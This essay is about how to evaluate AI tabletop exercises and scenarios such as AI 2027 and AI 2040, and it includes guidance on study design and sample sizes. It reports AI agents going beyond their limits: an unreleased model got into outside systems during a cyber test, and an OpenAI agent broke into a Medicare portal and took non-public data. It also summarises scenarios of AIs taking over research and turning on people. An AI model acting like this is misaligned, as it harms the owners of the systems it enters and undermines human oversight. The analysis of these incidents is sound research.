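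eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

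This pause closely resembles the scenario OpenAI published in 2023. In both, the danger is the model's hacking ability, and the company stops training until it has better safeguards. A reader could easily conclude that imagining the situation helped OpenAI handle it.

But there are two simpler explanations. A real model had just got into systems it was not supposed to enter, which would alarm even a company that had never held a drill. OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it has specified good enough safeguards. The 2023 scenario illustrated an earlier version of that rule, so the resemblance may only mean that OpenAI roughly followed its policy.

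An exercise might still have made the pause faster or less chaotic. OpenAI could check this by comparing its incident logs with the notes from any exercise it held before July. If nobody in the exercise knew who could stop a training run, but one person stopped it within an hour during the real incident, the exercise probably helped. Without such records, there is no good public evidence that an exercise changed a safety decision at either company.

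### How exercises fed into AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), the best-known AI scenario, credits about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people among its influences. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

In the published version of AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain stays three to nine months ahead of its competitors while its AI agents take over more and more of its research. The authors first wrote an ending in which the race continues and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. They then added a branch in which OpenBrain slows down and people keep control, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

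The exercises plausibly improved the story, since players often try things an author would not think of. To find out how much, an evaluator could look for plot turns that appear in the game notes before they appear in a draft. The scrapped version would be particularly useful for this.

The exercises are weak evidence for the scenario, though, since a game may resemble it only because the players and the facilitator shared its assumptions.

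### How the predictions have held up

Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that they made concrete predictions so people could judge years later who was right. Some predictions are easy to check, such as the one that the fictional company OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times as many as they estimate for GPT-4. Others leave more room for argument, such as the prediction that AI agents in mid-2025 would be impressive but unreliable.

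Readers had some reason to take the scenario seriously, because Daniel Kokotajlo had written a similar one in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he predicted sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs that cost $100 million, and AI models that reason step by step. But the authors picked these successes themselves and concede that the earlier scenario also got many things wrong, so these examples don't show how often his forecasts are right.

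In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantities it had forecast were growing at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take about 51 months and happen around the middle of 2029. The project deserves credit for publishing a result that showed its forecast was too fast. An outside grader would still be better, especially for the qualitative predictions, where a sympathetic judge can easily count a near miss as a hit.

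The title of AI 2027 has also caused trouble. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less considers 2027 the most likely year, but still thinks it is 80 per cent likely to be wrong. Many people who remember the title probably never saw the note.

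The forecasting model behind the dates also had a serious weakness. It measured progress by the length of the tasks that AI could complete, and in one version each doubling of that length took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T.

With a first doubling of five months, AI could therefore do tasks of any length within 50 months. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal pointed out that the starting point hardly mattered in a model like this. AI that starts at one-hour tasks would take about 34 months to reach tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. AI that starts at one-minute tasks would need only about 7 months longer. If the doubling time stayed constant at five months, the weaker start would add about 30 months. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepted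 some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model.

In December 2025, a new model from the AI Futures Project put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) then sharply shortened its forecasts. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

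Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but a ministry should not build a plan around any one of these dates. Even if such an AI arrives in 2027, that would support only the scenario's timing. It would not show whether AIs would turn against people afterwards, or whether a slowdown would prevent it.

### Who read it and what they did

Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue developing it.

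This is good evidence that the scenario got the vice president's attention, since he said so himself within weeks of its publication, but it doesn't show that he changed his mind. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. His worry about China in May fits what he already believed, but he could also have got it from the scenario, so his answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the scenario affected him.

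Mentions in legislatures need the same care. A politician who brings up *AI 2027* at a hearing may have read it, but could be using it to support an existing position. A bill whose wording changed after the sponsor's staff talked to the scenario's authors would be better evidence of influence.

Other warnings compete for politicians' attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to this estimate by calling on senators to meet about the danger, according to Axios.

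The scenario's authors do not seem to think they have persuaded the companies. *AI 2040*, their later scenario, guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the dangers and are going ahead anyway. That guess may be wrong, but the authors would have good reason to claim more influence if they thought they had it.

OpenAI's pause in July 2026 came fifteen months after *AI 2027* appeared, and Altman attributed the pause to the break-in. The scenario may have prepared people at the company to take such an incident seriously. Shell made a similar claim about its managers and the 1973 oil embargo. Supporting the claim about OpenAI would require evidence from the time, such as a message sent during the break-in that compared it to the scenario.

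### Whether the story encourages a race

Soon after *AI 2027* was published, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that it could help bring about the future it warns of. In her view, the scenario made a frightening outcome look unavoidable and obscured the points at which people could still act. An official who finishes the story convinced that China is a few months behind may decide to speed up AI development.

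Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the scenario's front page that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They also wrote the slowdown ending, invited people to argue with them, and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But a story can still affect readers who don't take it as advice. Both endings start with OpenBrain holding a small lead, so even readers who prefer the hopeful one have spent time imagining a close race.

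The American government was committed to racing before *AI 2027* was published. President Trump ordered a plan for American leadership in AI in January 2025, and Vance gave the Paris speech in February. The companies also had their own reasons to race. Axios calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. If that is right, the companies would probably race even if nobody had written *AI 2027*. The scenario may have made the race seem more natural to some readers, but it seems unlikely to have been a major cause.

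The objection that one detailed scenario draws attention away from other possibilities is harder to answer. *AI 2027* acknowledges that it describes only one of many possible futures. But it drew on 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 reviewers, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote it to make it engaging. A prize of a few thousand dollars for alternative scenarios is unlikely to produce one developed with the same resources. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues instead that AI will spread through society over decades, as earlier technologies did. It makes an argument rather than telling a story, and gradual change gives readers fewer scenes to remember.

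Vivid detail makes a scenario feel more likely than it is, so the attention a scenario gets is a poor guide to its probability. Officials who want to use *AI 2027* should read it alongside at least one scenario by different writers, and estimate how likely each is before discussing either.

### AI 2040 and its recommended plan

Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* later helped to write *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a scenario that instead describes what they think governments should do. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at everything. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement modelled on nuclear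 deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power.

The paper calls its plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and explains what that covers more precisely than most organisers do. It says governments are not expected to adopt the plan, but it predicts what would happen if they did. Like the claim that hospitals would cope if the Calder ministry kept a paper ordering system, this conditional prediction needs evidence that the plan would work. If no government ever tries the plan, nobody will be able to check the prediction directly.

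To write their plan, Larsen and colleagues again drew on tabletop exercises and on conversations with policymakers, national security experts and people at the leading AI companies. The exercises may have exposed faults in earlier drafts. The best evidence of this would be a list of the provisions the team changed after a game, with the move that prompted each change.

They defend the story format with an idea they call "scenario scrutiny". Supporters of a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible account of how it succeeds before they recommend it. They think most AI proposals would fail this test, because the writer would run into steps that do not work or side effects that nobody had mentioned. The test is good for finding gaps. In the Calder example, anyone writing out the emergency shutdown hour by hour would soon have to decide who telephones the hospitals. But a writer who wants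 the plan to succeed can choose convenient events, and will probably find the finished story more convincing than it deserves.

The timeline is a convenient choice that can matter. In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, "only in the nick of time". The project's November 2026 forecast says AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The authors explain that a concrete story needed concrete dates, that they are unsure how much time is left, and that they want something like the plan soon. That is a fair defence of the recommendation, but if the November forecast is right, the story gives negotiators about two years they would not have, and the authors should test a version in which the deal has to be reached in 2027.

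*AI 2040* answers the charge of crowding out better than its predecessor did, because it compares Plan A with four alternatives, which it presents as the main ways the United States could respond. But the comparison was still written by people who prefer Plan A. A supporter of each rival plan should write the account of how that plan succeeds, and an exercise with the same players and umpires could then test all five plans.

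The authors also do not expect the leading company to slow down on its own to reduce the risk of human extinction. The pauses of 2026 are modest evidence against this view, since OpenAI stopped its largest planned training run without an international deal. But OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work after their July slowdown once they had new safeguards, and neither pause was nearly as long as the delay of more than ten years in Plan A.

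Any influence that *AI 2040* has on governments will be difficult to trace, because many people already want to slow AI down. Curi lists Democratic proposals to pause advanced AI development or ban superintelligence, and politicians could support either without having read the scenario. Some of Plan A's other features are much more distinctive. If a government proposed to publish all AI research, help dozens of companies catch up, and leave each country able to destroy the others' computing power, an evaluator would have good reason to ask whether its officials had read *AI 2040*.

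## Planning an evaluation before the exercise is run

In most of the cases so far, nobody recorded before the exercise what the decision-makers intended to do. An evaluator who arrives a year later has to reconstruct those intentions from old drafts and people's memories, and people tend to remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were. An organiser who starts a month before the exercise can ask the decision-makers what they intend to do and write down the answers.

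### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the Calder ministry must decide whether to spend £2 million a year on a paper-based ordering system for hospitals. The organisers first write down the decision, who will make it and by when. In this case, the ministry's finance director will decide before her budget closes on 31 March. A goal like "improving our readiness for AI incidents" has no decision-maker or deadline, so nobody could tell whether an exercise had changed it.

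Next, somebody asks the finance director what she would do if she had to decide today, and how sure she is. Asking how sure she is reveals smaller changes. If she is 90 per cent sure she would refuse before the exercise and 60 per cent sure afterwards, the exercise may have taught her something even though she would still refuse.

Then she names a result that the exercise could produce and that would change her mind. If she can't name one, the exercise may still be good training, but it is unlikely to inform this decision, and the organisers should evaluate it as training.

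| Entry | The finance director's answer on 1 February |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to fund a paper ordering system from April |
| Present intention | Refuse |
| Confidence | 70 per cent |
| What would change her mind | Neither hospital manager can explain how to get an urgent drug within four hours once the agent is off |
| What would make her surer | Both can, and a pharmacist agrees that it would work |

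The organisers give a sealed copy to somebody outside the team. The umpire should not see it, because an umpire who knows which result would release £2 million may steer the game towards that result, or overcorrect to seem fair.

The organisers ask the finance director the same questions immediately after the exercise, before the closing discussion can influence her, and again after 6 and 12 months. Her first answers show how the exercise affected her opinion. By six months, some of the alarm will have worn off. By twelve, the ministry will have been through a budget, so what she signed will matter more than her opinion. In the later interviews, the organisers should also ask what else has happened, such as a real drug shortage or a new minister.

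Finally, an outsider uses process tracing to check budget bids, drafts and minutes against the sealed record. The organisers and the outsider should agree beforehand which of these documents will be read, so that nobody can later select only the favourable ones. The finance director's own account is not enough, because the director may want to seem open-minded or consistent.

Even with all this, organisers cannot be sure what the finance director would have decided without the exercise. The record shows what she intended in February, but a shortage in March might have changed her mind anyway. There is only one finance director, so there is no comparison group. Organisers can estimate the effects on players' knowledge and opinions more reliably, because there are more players.

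### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Whether players thought the day was worthwhile | Whether they learned anything |
| Same questions before and after | Whether their knowledge or opinions changed | Whether the exercise caused the change |
| Comparison group that reads a briefing | What playing adds to reading | Which part of the exercise made the difference |
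| Random assignment to different scenarios | How far the story determined the recommendations | Whether either set of recommendations is right |
| Interviews with people who did not play | Whether the findings reached anybody else | Whether those people would have acted anyway |

Players can enjoy an exercise and gain confidence from it while learning very little. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* describes an exercise for 18 trainee emergency doctors. Their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and everyone who answered the final survey called the format effective, but their scores on the medical questions went only from 63 to 64 per cent. If the organisers had asked only about satisfaction and confidence, they would have reported a success. Only 13 people answered the survey afterwards, compared with 22 before, so it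 could have missed a modest gain in knowledge.

Tabletop exercises can also teach people a good deal. In *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, nurses' average knowledge score rose from 11.4 to 16.7. To find out whether their own exercise taught people anything, organisers need questions with checkable answers. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, staff of shared care settings in Toronto rated their own knowledge and preparedness on a 12-item questionnaire. Asking them when they would declare an outbreak would have been more informative. The Calder organisers could ask players to name the person who can order a shutdown, then check their answers.

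Opinions are harder to interpret because there is no known answer to check them against. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and Kestin put counterarguments to him on stage. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but only because people chose from wide ranges and the middle answer moved up by one range. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

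A before-and-after survey like this cannot show whether the arguments or the setting changed people's answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about extinction may have felt pressure to give a higher number. The survey also did not test whether the change lasted. Organisers of an AI exercise would have the same two problems, and the pressure would be greater if the players' boss were in the room.

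Following people for longer deals with only one of these problems. In *Development and evaluation of a leadership training program*, 41 people in China took a knowledge test before a training course for public health emergencies, just after it and a year later. Their average score rose from 21.6 to 31.6 and then held at 32.3. On the part of the test about analysing emergencies, they improved a lot more in the year after the course. Experience at work probably explains some of that later gain, but an evaluator without a comparison group might have credited it to the course.

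A group that only reads would help with this. It would also test whether a morning of senior officials' time achieves more than a memo, which sponsors should ask more often. *The Effectiveness of Two Interventions for Improving Knowledge of Emergency Preparedness* describes a trial that could serve as a model. It randomly assigned New Yorkers who had been exposed to the attacks of 11 September 2001 to either a telephone-based programme or a brochure in the post. For Calder, half of the willing officials, chosen at random, could play while the other half read six pages with the same facts. The readers could play a month later, after answering the questions, so that nobody misses the exercise because of the random assignment.

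Experimental wargaming relies on randomly assigning players to different scenarios. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) explains that designers simplify the game so that they can vary one feature, such as whether players get AI advice, and repeat it dozens or hundreds of times. One of the larger examples concerned cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Each team was randomly assigned to have such a weapon, be vulnerable to one, both or neither. Schneider reports in *International Crisis Stability War Game* that 580 players in 115 teams took part, with no opposing team and no adjudication. Every team therefore faced the same second move whatever it had done in the first, which makes the teams easy to compare but removes much of what defines a wargame.

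The easiest way to find out whether a finding reached anyone outside the exercise is to interview people who did not play. Wack did something similar when he counted how many of Shell's decision centres had acted. For Calder, the evaluator could ring the duty officer on a Saturday and ask for the company's weekend number.

### How many people it takes

Suppose organisers want to compare two groups' answers to a question like "How much should the ministry spend on shutdown switches?" People's answers vary, and the standard deviation measures by how much. A difference of half a standard deviation is moderate: the average person in one group would give a higher answer than about 69 per cent of the other group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, each group needs about

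n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. With d = 0.5, this gives 63, and a small correction brings it to 64.

If the players' answers were independent, each group would need four sessions of 16 people. But players who spend a morning together hear the same arguments and the same umpire, so the organisers have to multiply the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)r, as they do for several games under one facilitator. Here m is the number of people in a session and r is the correlation between their answers. With 16 people and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.5. Each group then needs 160 people, or 10 sessions, and the whole test needs 20 sessions.

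The result is sensitive to the correlation, which organisers can only guess until they have collected individual answers. If the correlation were 0.3, each group would need 22 sessions.

The table shows the smallest difference that RAND's exercises could have detected with 80 per cent power if RAND had split each series evenly between two versions, again with a correlation of 0.1.

| Series | Size | Smallest detectable difference |
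|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 participants | 1.2 standard deviations |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 participants | 0.7 standard deviations |
| All nine scenarios in roughly the first year | 52 runs, about 700 places | 0.3 standard deviations |

The four runs that Smith and colleagues report, two per version, could have detected only an enormous difference, and perhaps not even that. The ten runs of Viral Uplift would have been half of what the test needs. But Girven counted more than 1,400 player hours in the first year, or about 700 places at two hours each, which is more than enough for a proper comparison. RAND spread these runs over nine scenarios because it wanted to explore many problems, so making the comparison would have reduced the variety of scenarios more than it increased spending.

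Comparing players with people who read a briefing alone takes fewer sessions than comparing two groups of players, because the readers do not influence one another. A comparison of 112 players in seven sessions with 112 readers has as much statistical power as one between two groups of 160 players (3.5 ÷ 112 equals 2 ÷ 64). Asking everyone the same question beforehand also reduces the number of participants needed, by roughly half if the correlation between earlier and later answers is about 0.7.

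A team that writes one joint recommendation counts as a single answer, so a comparison would need about 64 teams per group. This makes some published results less informative than they look. Lamparth and colleagues divided their 214 experts into 48 teams and told each team, at random, that a new AI weapon was more or less accurate and that its crew had more or less training. Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended. But with 24 teams in each group, a study would fail about two times in three to detect a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of teams choosing a given action.

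CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* has a more serious version of this problem. In early 2023 the think tank ran two exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. It randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing about a crisis with a nuclear rival, except that only one group knew how advanced the rival's military AI was. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and CSIS counts this against the view that AI inherently makes crises escalate. The design was good, but with 14 or 15 people per group, the sample was far too small for that conclusion. The study could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, even if the players' discussions had not influenced their choices.

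### Testing for framing with two scenarios

To test for framing, organisers ask the same question of two groups who have played different versions of the story. In one version of the Calder exercise, the agent uses the administrators' passwords on its own. In the other, a criminal gang has stolen the passwords and is steering the agent. The hospitals, the timing and the missing log stay the same. Each facilitator runs both versions equally often, and the organisers assign players to a version at random.

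The question has to be about the real world, so the organisers should ask the Calder players to divide next year's actual safety budget between password security, shutdown switches, paper backups and anything the players want to add. If the organisers ask how to handle the incident, the groups ought to disagree, because the right response depends on the scenario. Police can arrest a gang, for example. Similarly, the human teams in Lamparth's wargame responded differently to a China that wanted to escalate and a China that wanted to keep the status quo, and that difference is not a bias.

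The rogue-agent story and the gang story are both invented, so neither is evidence of how often agents or gangs cause trouble. If players given the rogue-agent story spend half the budget on shutdown switches, players given the gang story spend a fifth, and the difference is too large to be chance, the story probably caused it. But a story can also remind players of something true, such as a real theft of passwords, so everyone should get the same page of real incidents of both kinds before play.

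A third group that reads that page without playing would show which story had changed people's views. If all the groups make the same recommendation, this choice of villain did not matter, although the players may have already favored that recommendation. Their answers from before the exercise would show whether they did.

Twenty sessions is a lot for one ministry, but a written version is feasible. The organisers could randomly send each of 128 officials one of two short stories and ask them to divide the budget alone, which takes ten minutes. A story that changes the written answers is worth testing properly in play, though one that doesn't might still have an effect in a two-hour game, which is more absorbing. Designers can also use AI players to choose which details to vary, as League and Dawson did when they replayed their crisis with extra nuclear weapons.

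### The Medicare breach as a check

A real incident can show whether an exercise rehearsed the right problem. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

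| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
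| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told | 92 |

OpenAI therefore had a record of the breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that the delay angered the prime minister. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

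The officials who played RAND Europe's exercises had run into part of this problem when they found that they depended on whatever the developer chose to share. Shamir and colleagues report that the players' priorities included structured flows of information between developers and governments. Their report came out on 1 July, more than two months before OpenAI's email, so it was not written with hindsight. The players had also lost time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. According to PM&C, Australian officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so the government did not consider its wider implications early.

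In the exercises, the European players knew from the start that criminals were misusing an AI model, and had to get the developer to tell them more. In the breach, the Australians did not know there was anything to ask about, a difference that matters more for disclosure. The developer's own agent had also caused the breach, so the company had to report on itself. The list of issues that dominated the European discussions does not include a warning that is received but not read.

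This supports josephtlucas's complaint about CISA's exercise, that "information sharing" is too broad to rehearse. He wanted organisers to identify the specific information each party lacks. The Australian evidence suggests that a useful exercise would test whether a developer knows whom to call and whether the message reaches someone who can act on it. The Calder organisers could send an email to the ministry's real tip-off inbox at 2.42 on a Thursday morning and time how long it takes to reach the person who can order a shutdown.

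There is no public evidence that the Australians who handled the breach had taken part in an exercise, or that an exercise made them faster or slower. PM&C says the government's procedures were well tested for malicious cyber activity but not designed for a novel incident like this one. That is a reason to vary the scenarios in any series of exercises.

The breach will also complicate later claims that an exercise influenced policy. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations in November but has not yet created a new duty to report. If it does, an organiser who says that an exercise produced the rule will have to explain why the breach alone would not have produced it.

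Organisers who want to check an exercise against real incidents should decide beforehand which incidents will count. For example, they could write down that the players expect a developer to tell the government about an incident within three days, and compare this with the first AI incident in the next year that affects a public service. If they choose the incident afterwards, they will probably pick one that resembles their scenario.

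### Practical objections

For a classified exercise, the ministry could keep all of these records at the same classification as the game and publish only the totals, such as how many exercises had a named decision and how often the owner's intention changed. In open research, Lamparth and colleagues obtained the players' consent and an ethics board's approval, and released their data and code except for information that would violate the players' privacy. Secrecy makes it harder to find an outside auditor, because people with the right clearance often work for the organisation they would be checking. An auditor from another ministry is a reasonable compromise.

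Busy officials will not fill in long questionnaires, but they might answer five questions on a card, which the organisers should collect before anyone leaves. Kestin and Soares could match only 89 of about 180 people over a single evening, and matching people over a year is much harder because officials change jobs. If a third of the players in each session do not answer at twelve months, each group needs about 12 sessions instead of 10. To track the decision itself, it makes sense to follow the post as well as the person, for example by asking a new finance director what her predecessor left in the file.

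Most organisers will run only a handful of sessions, which is too few to compare averages. The sealed record and the document check still work with one session. A contributor to War on the Rocks points out that much of the value of a game played once or twice lies in how and why players decide. Their reasons are often easier to check than their recommendations. If the Calder players keep the agent running because they believe the hospitals have thrown away their paper forms, someone can ring the hospitals and ask. Organisers of a longer series can ask the same five questions every time and pool the answers later. In HAIWIRE, the AI-incident exercise that Hogan and Brennen simulated, players already draw their incident and injects at random, so organisers could start building a comparison just by recording the draws and the answers.

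The worry that measurement inhibits frank talk is harder to answer. An official who knows that an auditor will read her words may defend the ministry's plan instead of admitting that she has never read it. The evaluator can avoid some of this by working from the cards, marked with a code that each player chooses, and not attributing anything said in the discussion. But anyone could still recognise the finance director's card. She would also take a risk by recording that she was 70 per cent sure of refusing a backup system, because a hospital might run out of drugs the following week. The auditor could hold her answers and report only whether they changed. If she still refuses, the evaluator could use a dated copy of the draft budget, which is weaker evidence, but she would not have to provide anything more.

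Organizers of a series as long as RAND's could measure how much the cards inhibit people. They could use the cards in a randomly chosen half of the sessions and have notetakers in every session count how often a player admits to not knowing something.
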